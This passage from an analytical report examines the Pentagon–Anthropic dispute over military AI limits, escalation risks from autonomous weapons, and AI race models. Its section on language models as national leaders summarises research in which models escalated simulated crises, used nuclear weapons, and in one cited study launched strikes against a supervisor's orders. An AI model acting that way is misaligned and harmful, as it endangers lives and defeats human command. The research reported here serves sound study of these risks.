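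The two sides' disagreement depends heavily on what "lawful" rules out. For autonomous weapons, it rules out little beyond what the laws of war already forbid, because Hegseth can rewrite Directive 3000.09. Congress requires the department to report changes to the directive within 30 days, but it has not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on their reliability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon is right in principle that the law should decide, but the executive branch currently makes most of these decisions.

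A company's contract is a poor substitute for legislation. Nobody outside the negotiations can amend it, and Anthropic could have dropped its remaining limits at any time, as it had dropped most of the others. But Anthropic was asking for a limit on a subject that Congress had mostly left alone, not overriding a decision that Congress had made.

### The two court cases

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and each led to a separate case. Anthropic filed both on March 9.

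| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product in order to deny its function, whatever their motive (the majority's reading) |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
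| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the designation for the time being | April 8: declined to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: set the designation aside | September 25: upheld the designation by 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Hegseth and Trump had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticizing them. She noted that Anthropic had kept its limits for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave the company a top-secret clearance. The record contains no mention of a supply chain risk before the argument became public. Michael's memorandum partly blamed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

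The appeals court in Washington reached a different conclusion about motive. Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its views on AI safety. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought only the company's conduct mattered under the law. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand.

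Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the 2018 law to cover deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's likely replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Katsas's explanation is more worrying for other suppliers than Lin's. Another company could keep its limits and negotiate quietly if Anthropic suffered because of its public criticism, but discretion will not help if Anthropic suffered because it refused a contract term. Anthropic has made a similar argument in asking the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its claim that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

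Anthropic filed that request on October 13. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

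Even a complete victory in court would not restore Anthropic's limits, because the government could still refuse to buy from it. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI suppliers, and Anthropic agrees. The cases will decide how severely the government can punish a supplier that refuses its terms.

### NSPM-11 makes the dispute into a rule

Trump responded to the dispute in June with NSPM-11. He made it policy that no company should be able to block or alter a system that American forces depend on. Agencies may end the contracts of a supplier that shows a pattern of violating this policy, though limited waivers are possible.

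The termination clause in NSPM-11 is milder than Hegseth's February announcement, which tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that sells to the military. A supplier that loses a contract under the clause loses one customer, and the word "pattern" suggests that a single disagreement would not be enough to end a contract. But NSPM-11 applies to every supplier, and it will be harder to challenge as retaliation because it does not name a particular company.

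It is less clear whether the clause covers limits like Anthropic's, which forbade certain uses but could not physically block them. Officials could argue that a company insisting on such limits is trying to block lawful operations. The waivers could let an agency keep a supplier whose model it cannot easily replace, which would give the company with the best model the most room to set limits.

The rule could also make some safety work harder. Suppose a supplier discovers that a model the military is already using misidentifies ambulances. If the supplier can't alter the system, it has to persuade officials to install a corrected version, and they may be reluctant to interrupt an operation. This drawback is probably worth accepting to keep a company from switching off a weapon in wartime, provided that officials act on such warnings quickly.

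### When one supplier refuses

Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Three days later, within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon.

OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his employees and accused both parties of lying about it. He was a competitor who had just lost the business, so his description warrants some caution. If the layer can refuse requests, OpenAI has more technical control over military use than Anthropic ever had with Claude, and the Pentagon has accepted something close to what it said it feared. If it can't, it may add little to existing law.

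The same caution applies to Google and any other company that says it has kept limits. Under the January order, every new contract for AI services must allow any lawful use. A supplier can still promise that the military will not use its model for illegal surveillance, but that surveillance is already against the law. A limit restrains the Pentagon only if it forbids something the law allows, and Hegseth ordered his department to stop accepting such limits.

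The more suppliers there are, the less any one of them can achieve by refusing. Suppose five companies could do a job and each independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing it on principle. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent, so the Pentagon would find a willing supplier about two-thirds of the time. With ten companies, it would find one almost 90 percent of the time.

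If the leading AI companies announced the same limit, each would lose less by keeping it. But Anthropic's experience gives the companies watching it a strong reason not to announce one. Anthropic told the court that the full set of penalties could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, many times the value of its $200 million agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in work for the Food and Drug Administration that had nothing to do with weapons.

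Still, suppliers are not perfectly interchangeable. Hegseth allowed six months for the switch, and trade associations said that partnerships had been frozen and that companies had to re-engineer products built with Claude. The better a model is than its competitors, the more a military loses by giving it up. Employees can also push their companies toward restraint. Some at OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

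Amodei seems to have understood that his refusal could do little on its own. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider without disrupting operations, which suggests he aimed to keep Claude out of uses he thought unsafe rather than to stop the military from using any AI in those ways.

### Race logic, or a dispute over who decides

There is some reason to think that the race for an AI lead influenced the Pentagon's behavior. The "any lawful use" rule comes from the same January strategy as Hegseth's orders about speed, and a supplier's limits could slow the department down. The appeals court also gave weight to urgency in April, when it declined to interfere with how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

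Most of the evidence, however, points to a dispute over who decides how the military uses AI. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China or any other rival when they announced the break on February 27. Both complained that a company was trying to dictate to the military. The rivalry with China was just as real in July 2025, when Hegseth's department signed an agreement with Anthropic that kept both limits.

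The Pentagon also gave up a model that its own defense secretary called exquisite, over two uses that its spokesman said it did not want. A government that cared only about its lead would have found that hard to do. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former officials have argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's edge in AI, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Parts of the government apparently still wanted the company's technology. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

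The Pentagon could answer that an unreliable supplier is no advantage, however good its product, and that it accepted a short-term loss to avoid a worse one in wartime. That is a coherent reason for changing suppliers, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth wanted to stop a company that sells boots or fuel to the military from using Claude in its own offices.

The surveillance limit is the hardest part of the dispute to explain by competition with a rival. Monitoring Americans would do little to help US forces defeat China's, yet Hegseth rejected a limit on it just as he rejected one on autonomous weapons. Competition better explains the dispute over those weapons, and Amodei partly shared that reasoning. He thought the United States might eventually need them, but he objected to fielding them before they worked.

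## How competing military AI could start or widen a war

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons that did not yet work, but weapons that work well could also make wars more frequent or more violent. Leaders may go to war more readily when machines take the risks, and automated forces may start fighting before anyone can stop them. A nuclear-armed state may panic if it thinks a rival can find its hidden missiles. Researchers call it "escalation" when a conflict becomes more violent, widens in scope or draws in more parties, whether or not anyone intended it.

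### Fewer soldiers at risk

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that when autonomous weapons replace soldiers, the attacking country loses fewer of its own people. Voters and legislators then have less reason to object, so leaders can start or continue wars that would otherwise lose them too much support. The paper makes the generous assumption that the weapons would kill no more civilians than soldiers do. Its argument therefore doesn't depend on malfunctions, and it gets stronger as the weapons improve.

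A strong state could invade a weak one with little opposition at home. The weak state, with few enemy soldiers to fight, might turn to terrorism or assassination to inflict losses on the invader. Between powers of similar strength, Simmons-Edler and colleagues expected more small clashes, any of which could grow into a larger war.

Some evidence supports the political part of this. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that it did not need authorization to keep bombing Libya, partly because the operation involved no American ground troops and little risk of American casualties. It could make that argument without autonomous weapons because aircraft and missiles had already removed most of the danger. AI may therefore change less in air campaigns than on the ground, where a state that wants to take and hold territory still has to send soldiers because machines can't yet do most of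 that work.

Fear of losing soldiers is only one reason to avoid war. A war between the United States and China would damage both economies and could end in nuclear attacks on cities, however many soldiers robots replaced. The argument that robots make war more likely by reducing military casualties is more convincing for attacks on weak states and for minor clashes between strong ones.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommended keeping a substantial number of people on the battlefield alongside machines and putting independent observers in command centers. The first proposal would keep war politically difficult by deliberately leaving soldiers in danger. Few commanders or parents would accept that if a machine could do the job.

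### Machines that react to each other

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. An automated program had been selling many futures contracts, and high-speed trading programs began passing them back and forth. Nobody intended this "flash crash", which eased after an exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds.

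People who study autonomous weapons often use the crash as a warning. In *Army of None*, Scharre considers a "flash war" between automated forces and points out that war has no referee to call a time-out. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* adds that developers could never test how two adversaries' systems would interact.

Suppose two rival navies guard a strait with armed drone boats. Neither will share its software, so each has tested its boats only against a guess at the other's. One boat swerves to avoid a fishing vessel. A rival boat's software classifies the turn as an attack and fires, the first boat's fleet returns fire, and boats farther away join in. By the time an officer understands what is happening, both navies have lost boats and each may believe the other attacked first.

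Whether a fast automated exchange escalates depends on the rules commanders set, not on speed alone. Suppose the two sides automatically answer each attack with one 20 percent stronger, with a response every two seconds. After a minute, or 30 responses, the attacks would be about 237 times as strong as the first, though real fleets would run out of ammunition or targets long before reaching that level. If each response were instead 20 percent weaker, the attacks would shrink to almost nothing within the same minute. A navy can program its boats to hold fire unless hit, or to retreat and call an officer. Competition makes such rules less attractive, because a fleet that waits may lose its boats.

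The risk also varies by type of weapon. Missile defenses react at machine speed, but two of them cannot fight each other because they shoot only at what comes toward them. Programs that attack and defend computer networks could more plausibly fight each other. They can strike back within seconds, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover them.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) drew on the Cold War and the use of remotely controlled drones to argue that autonomous weapons would contribute to an arms race and make crises less stable. Chinese scholars have the same concern. According to the think tank CNAS (2021), they write of a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for people to control. Some Americans call a similar idea "hyperwar". Commanders who had handed control to machines might also find it hard to end the war.

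No publicly known battle has begun this way. The Patriot deaths in 2003 show that a fast automated system can misread what it detects, but only one side's machines were involved. The case for flash wars therefore rests heavily on the comparison with finance. That comparison is imperfect because traders make money by acting first thousands of times a day, while a navy at peace usually doesn't want its weapons to fire.

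### Fear for the nuclear deterrent

A nuclear-armed state deters attack because some of its weapons would survive a first strike and hit back. To make sure of this, it may hide missiles in submarines or on trucks that keep moving. AI that combines satellite images, radar and sonar could make them easier to find. The danger would then build in steps:

1. One state gets much better at finding submarines and mobile launchers, perhaps while trying to track ordinary forces.
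2. Its rival begins to doubt that enough of its own nuclear weapons would survive an attack.
3. The rival builds more weapons, keeps them on higher alert or lets local commanders fire them.
4. In a crisis, the rival's leaders have less time to check a warning, and may mistake a false alarm or a limited attack for the start of a first strike.
5. They fire because they expect to lose the weapons otherwise.

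In *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, Johnson warned that swarms of AI-guided drones could create "use-them-or-lose-them" situations between nuclear powers.

Disarming a rival completely would still be extremely hard. Suppose a state has 60 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. Six would survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.9 to the 60th power, or about 0.2 percent. Even at 98 percent per launcher, at least one would survive about 70 percent of the time, and a single launcher can destroy a city.

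The state that owns the launchers may find these numbers less comforting, because it would have only six of its 60 usable weapons left, and the attacker's missile defenses might stop some of those. The launchers' chances of survival may not be independent either, since a stolen code or a new kind of sensor could expose them all at once. A small submarine force can lose even fewer vessels before it stops working as a deterrent. Britain normally keeps a single missile submarine on patrol, so an enemy that could reliably track it could threaten the whole deterrent at sea.

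A state might react to a capability that its rival does not have. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, argues that the effect of AI on stability will depend as much on what states believe it can do as on what it can actually do. This is a problem for the American aim of a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. Chinese planners cannot know whether that advantage includes tracking their submarines, and they have good reason to assume the worst. This fear gets worse as one side's lead grows, whereas a flash war requires automated forces on both sides.

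Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports similar worries among experts convened by RAND, an American research organization. They thought better intelligence analysis could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable, and that commanders might launch a strike on the advice of an AI assistant that had received false information.

Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, is one possible answer to fears of a surprise attack. As RAND described the plan, a submarine would release the drone in the Arctic after an American first strike. It would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometers an hour, evade defenses on its own and hit the American coast. If it works, Russian leaders might worry less about a surprise attack and feel less pressure to fire early. But radio signals barely travel underwater, so Russia might have no way to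 call the drone back.

### A wargame in the East China Sea

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND examined some of these dangers in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players represented China, the United States and American allies in a future crisis in which both sides had many autonomous systems. The Americans and Japanese mostly left decisions to people and sent machines to the front. China relied more on AI for decisions and had more people in danger.

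The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan published an account of the moves. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of it. After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent submarine hunters, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths. China answered with a full missile attack on the allied fleets and declared victory after they withdrew. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

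RAND reported that the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, but in its account, people's misjudgments of each other seem at least as important. The American players could not interpret a move that an AI had recommended, and the Chinese players apparently thought destroying empty vehicles was a low-risk way to apply pressure. Players also changed how autonomous their weapons were to signal resolve. For example, the allies set their ships' missile defenses to full autonomy during an exercise, and China only watched.

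RAND concluded from a war game that escalation is much more likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed to attack than when people decide and machines fight. The allies used the second, safer arrangement, but it left them reacting to China, which largely determined when the conflict escalated. This is the disadvantage of restraint that concerns advocates of a technical lead. RAND's conclusion rests on a single exploratory game, and different players might have stopped at the blockade.

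### Language models as national leaders

Other researchers have replaced the human players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put copies of a model in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. They scored every action, giving −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use.

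All five models escalated at first, even in a scenario with no initial conflict, and none clearly tended to de-escalate later. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons in about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 percent of its actions, in one case with the stated reason "We have it! Let's use it."

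Those models are several generations old, but it is not clear that newer ones avoid the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 later models. Some of these models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent it.

Results like these are hard to interpret without knowing what people would do in the same position. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams for a wargame in which Chinese militia boats surround an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for opening fire and for using a new AI weapon. After learning that the president had used the weapon and that it had misfired and killed Chinese militiamen, they planned a response. The researchers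 also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulate whole teams facing the same crisis.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9, so the more capable models were not closer to human judgment. Even among expert teams that took de-escalatory actions in the first round, 65 percent took aggressive ones in the second, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4 and 86 percent for GPT-4o.

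The teams differed most clearly in how they reached their decisions. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the models that the players must argue. Their choices did not change significantly when they were all described as strict pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths. A president who used such a model to hear a range of opinions would get the same opinion from each simulated adviser.

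### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated 21 nuclear crises between pairs of models drawn from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both models announced an intended action and privately chose an actual one, which could be different. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed. Payne also gave nuclear-level actions a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more severe than the model had chosen, and only the model responsible was told that this was an accident.

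At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. When one side took a nuclear-level action, including a threat, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. The models never used any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to surrender. They reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's less extreme choices to that level.

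Deadlines made a large difference. In crises without one, GPT-5.2 was cautious, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games and losing every game to the other models. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent of the time. An official who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it safe. However, the deadlines came with different storylines, such as the survival of a regime, so Payne could not completely separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

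The rules also rewarded aggression. Each turn, territory shifted toward the side that had escalated more, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. A model that followed these incentives would escalate even if it had no particular tendency to favor nuclear weapons. The experiment also included only 21 games. It does show that nothing in these models' training reliably stopped them from using nuclear weapons when the rules of a game favored it.

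### Why the results differ so much

Later in 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend one of a few options. They varied the country the model was advising and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

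Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models with a board game in which only one country has nuclear weapons. The other country cannot retaliate, and launching a nuclear strike guarantees victory. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, with very different results:

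| Experiment | Situation | GPT-5.2's use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Crisis with no deadline | 17 percent of games |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | 100 percent of games |
| Touchent | Board game with no possible retaliation | 93 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advice to a nuclear-armed state, by multiple choice | Under 2 percent of answers |

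The percentages are not strictly comparable, because a game has many turns and so many chances to use a weapon. Even allowing for that, the results depend too much on how the researcher sets up the question to show how likely GPT-5.2 would be to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

The language a model works in can also affect whether it launches. When neither side was ahead in Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese ones. In another test, where its side was already winning easily, telling it to reason in Japanese about an English prompt cut launches from 93 to 37 percent. Touchent suggested that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims. But GPT-5.2 and four other models launched in most runs in either language, so switching languages is not a dependable safeguard.

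Jensen and colleagues found that the models also gave inconsistent answers when only the order of the options changed. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. The models recommended nuclear threats or use about three times as often when advising North Korea as when advising the United States (31 percent against 10 percent). Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy, and the researchers had no answers from human experts for comparison.

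The models had nothing to lose in these experiments. Neither do people in wargames, but people know what a burned city looks like and may have families in a city that could be attacked. More importantly, no military has publicly given a language model authority to start or escalate a war. The nearest real use is advice, as with the Claude model inside Maven. A model that suggests nuclear threats in a tenth of crises could make such threats seem more normal, and two officers who ask it the same question could get opposite answers. The experiments give good reason to worry about these risks, but they offer much weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, which mostly use other kinds of software and choose targets rather than national strategies.

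### Whether better information calms a crisis

Many wars and near-wars began with a mistake about what the other side was doing, and AI could help prevent some of those mistakes. Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020) at Sandia National Laboratories wrote that, in a space conflict, AI could strengthen deterrence by assessing threats faster and informing leaders in a crisis. Earlier warning of an attack gives a government more time to check whether the report is true.

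In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. Software that compared satellite data with other sources might have caught the error without relying on one man's judgment. But a leader could use faster warning to justify a faster response, which would eliminate the time gained.

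AI that finds hidden weapons could reassure one government and frighten another with the same information, as intelligence about Soviet missiles may have done in the Cold War. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The first spy satellites showed that it had very few, which removed an argument for an American crash program. In October 1961 an American official publicly described how large the American lead was. Some historians think this helped persuade Nikita Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the next year, which led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

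Current models are also weakest at the political judgment a leader most needs. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on the early stages of the 2026 war in the Middle East, giving them only what was known at each point. The models were more reliable about economics and logistics than about ambiguous politics among many actors. They first predicted that the fighting would be contained quickly, and their accounts turned to wider escalation and exhaustion only later. A model may therefore be much better at counting an enemy's fuel trucks than at judging whether the enemy intends to attack.

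### Losing a drone instead of a crew

Uncrewed aircraft provide some evidence on whether machines make escalation less likely. On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian sites, then called them off. He said the strikes might have killed about 150 people, which he thought was out of proportion to the loss of a drone. He also said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board. The United States reportedly responded with a cyberattack instead.

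Other cases fit this pattern. In September 2019, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles hit Saudi oil facilities and halved the country's crude production, according to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*. Washington blamed Iran and sent more forces to the region, but did not strike back. In March 2023, a Russian fighter hit an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and brought it down. The United States protested and continued its flights there.

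By contrast, a rocket attack in Iraq killed one American contractor in December 2019. The United States bombed the militia it held responsible, the militia's supporters attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, and about a week after the contractor's death Trump had the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani killed. The president and the main adversary were the same as in June. Tensions had grown since then, which may explain part of the stronger response, but a single death seems to have mattered more than the loss of a drone worth over $100 million.

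However, rivals may attack drones more often because nobody is inside. Iran said that in June 2019 it had also tracked a crewed American patrol plane near the drone it shot down, and chose not to fire at the plane. If losing a drone is a fifth as likely to bring retaliation as losing a crewed aircraft, but rivals shoot down drones five times as often, the number of retaliations stays the same. The players in RAND's wargame ran into this problem when China treated uncrewed ships and aircraft as safe targets.

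In all of these real cases, people decided what to attack. With an autonomous weapon, the victim would also have to guess whether anyone had meant to attack. That uncertainty could alarm a government that expects the worst. It could also help leaders who want to avoid a war, because they could accept a rival's claim that its software had malfunctioned, even if they did not quite believe it.

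## How a race changes the safety that developers choose

The safety of a military AI system depends heavily on choices its developers make long before anyone uses it in battle. They can spend time and computing power on making the system more capable or on checking that it behaves as intended. A developer who fears that a rival will finish first has a reason to do less checking, and economists and political scientists have built models to work out how much less.

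### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

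Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the follower must choose safety just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of a safe success. If the follower lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). So it undercuts the leader if

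*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*),

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. A leader that wants to win can therefore afford safety of at most Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more. This is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

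Supporters and critics of a race for a technical lead can both use this result. As the lead shrinks to nothing, the leader's safety does too, and disaster becomes almost certain, but a large enough lead removes the danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a similar worry about close races in 2024. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, that any arms control arrangement would probably be "extremely unstable" if the race was tight.

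But lowering enmity works just as well as extending the lead. Starting from the first row of the table, a leader reaches complete safety if Δ doubles or if *e* halves. A rival may also become more hostile when it sees the leader pulling away, which would reduce the safety gained from a longer lead. If doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 also raised enmity from 0.6 to 1, the leader's safety would rise only from 0.5 to 0.6.

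In this model, enmity (*e*) is how much worse losing is than a safe win, divided by how much worse a disaster is than a safe win. Suppose a government values a safe win at 100, a rival's safe win at 0 and a disaster at −300. Losing is then 100 worse than a safe win and a disaster is 400 worse, so *e* is 0.25. If the government valued a disaster at only −25, *e* would be 0.8. Two governments that came to fear a disaster more would therefore behave as if they had become friendlier, even if they disliked each other as much as before.

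The size of the lead, Δ, is unknown for the United States and China. A lead of 0.3 means that the follower would have to give up 0.3 of its safety to catch up, but no one knows how many months or computer chips that represents. The model is much more useful for showing which changes raise or lower the risk than for estimating how large the risk is.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk over many possible races, in which each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

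| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. This doesn't hold when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

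More surprisingly, information about the teams' positions can be harmful. A team that sees a rival just behind it has a clear reason to cut safety, whereas a team that knows nothing about its position cannot tell whether doing so would change the result. In this model, though, complete openness can still be safer than partial knowledge when enmity is low and skill counts for little.

The case against openness is weaker when luck plays a part. In Armstrong's model the side with the highest score always wins, but research is rarely so predictable. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let the lower-scoring side win some of the time. They found that letting both sides see each other's capabilities increases the risk only if small leads are highly decisive. In one of their examples, openness is safer unless a score advantage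 of 0.1 gives a side more than about a 65 percent chance of winning. AI research could be above or below that threshold. A lead in computing power may be fairly decisive if progress comes mostly from using more chips, but much less so if it depends on new ideas.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared their results with historical races, including the one set off by the imagined Soviet missile lead of the late 1950s. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Better information might have slowed the Americans down. However, that case is about how many missiles the two countries built, not how carefully they built them.

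### Whether a leader spends its lead on safety

The Δ/*e* formula gives the most safety a leader can choose without losing the race, though a leader may choose less. In Armstrong's model, the leader chooses this maximum because winning by a day is worth as much as winning by a year. Doing so uses up its lead. When Δ is 0.3 and *e* is 0.6, the leader settles on safety of 0.5 and the follower on 0.2, so their scores are level and the leader only just wins.

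The argument that a lead makes restraint easier fits poorly with the way Washington has pursued one. In NSPM-11, Trump promised a lasting advantage, and officials who have to preserve a lead cannot also use it up by adding months of testing.

A leader may also profit from going faster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms whose profits grow with their own capability and shrink with their rival's. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' top speed of AI development. The risk of disaster begins when the more capable firm's AI exceeds what safety research can handle.

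Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high enough, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between those levels, either racing or restraint can be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In one example from this middle range, a leader whose rival always races earns 0.345 by racing too and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up. A firm that cares only about profit would still race, even though the difference is only about 1.5 percent.

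If safety research is already far behind, a leader keeps racing even when its rival would cooperate, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while its existing systems stayed dangerous. A lead is therefore least likely to improve safety when safety research is furthest behind. As in the repeated game over using AI in battle, slow detection makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a hidden lead before it releases a model.

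Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analyzed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs in a laboratory game. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Each unsafe move raised that player's own risk of a setback. Players who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe move a little less often, and players who were behind tended to choose it more often.

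This is weak evidence. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of its two fullest versions. The results did not support the hypotheses they had registered beforehand. For example, players took about as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. An opponent's previous move was a more reliable predictor, with players more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so.

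The leaders of AI companies have shown some interest in using their position to improve safety. Fudenberg and Koh note that Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. The Pentagon has moved in the opposite direction with Hegseth's 30-day rule for adopting new models.

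### When a lead or a safety advance backfires

In Armstrong's model, a follower never causes a disaster because the leader always wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops that assumption, and a lead can then make the race more dangerous. In this model, two states learn about a technology over time, and each can deploy it now or wait to understand it better. A disaster would be worse for either state than losing the race.

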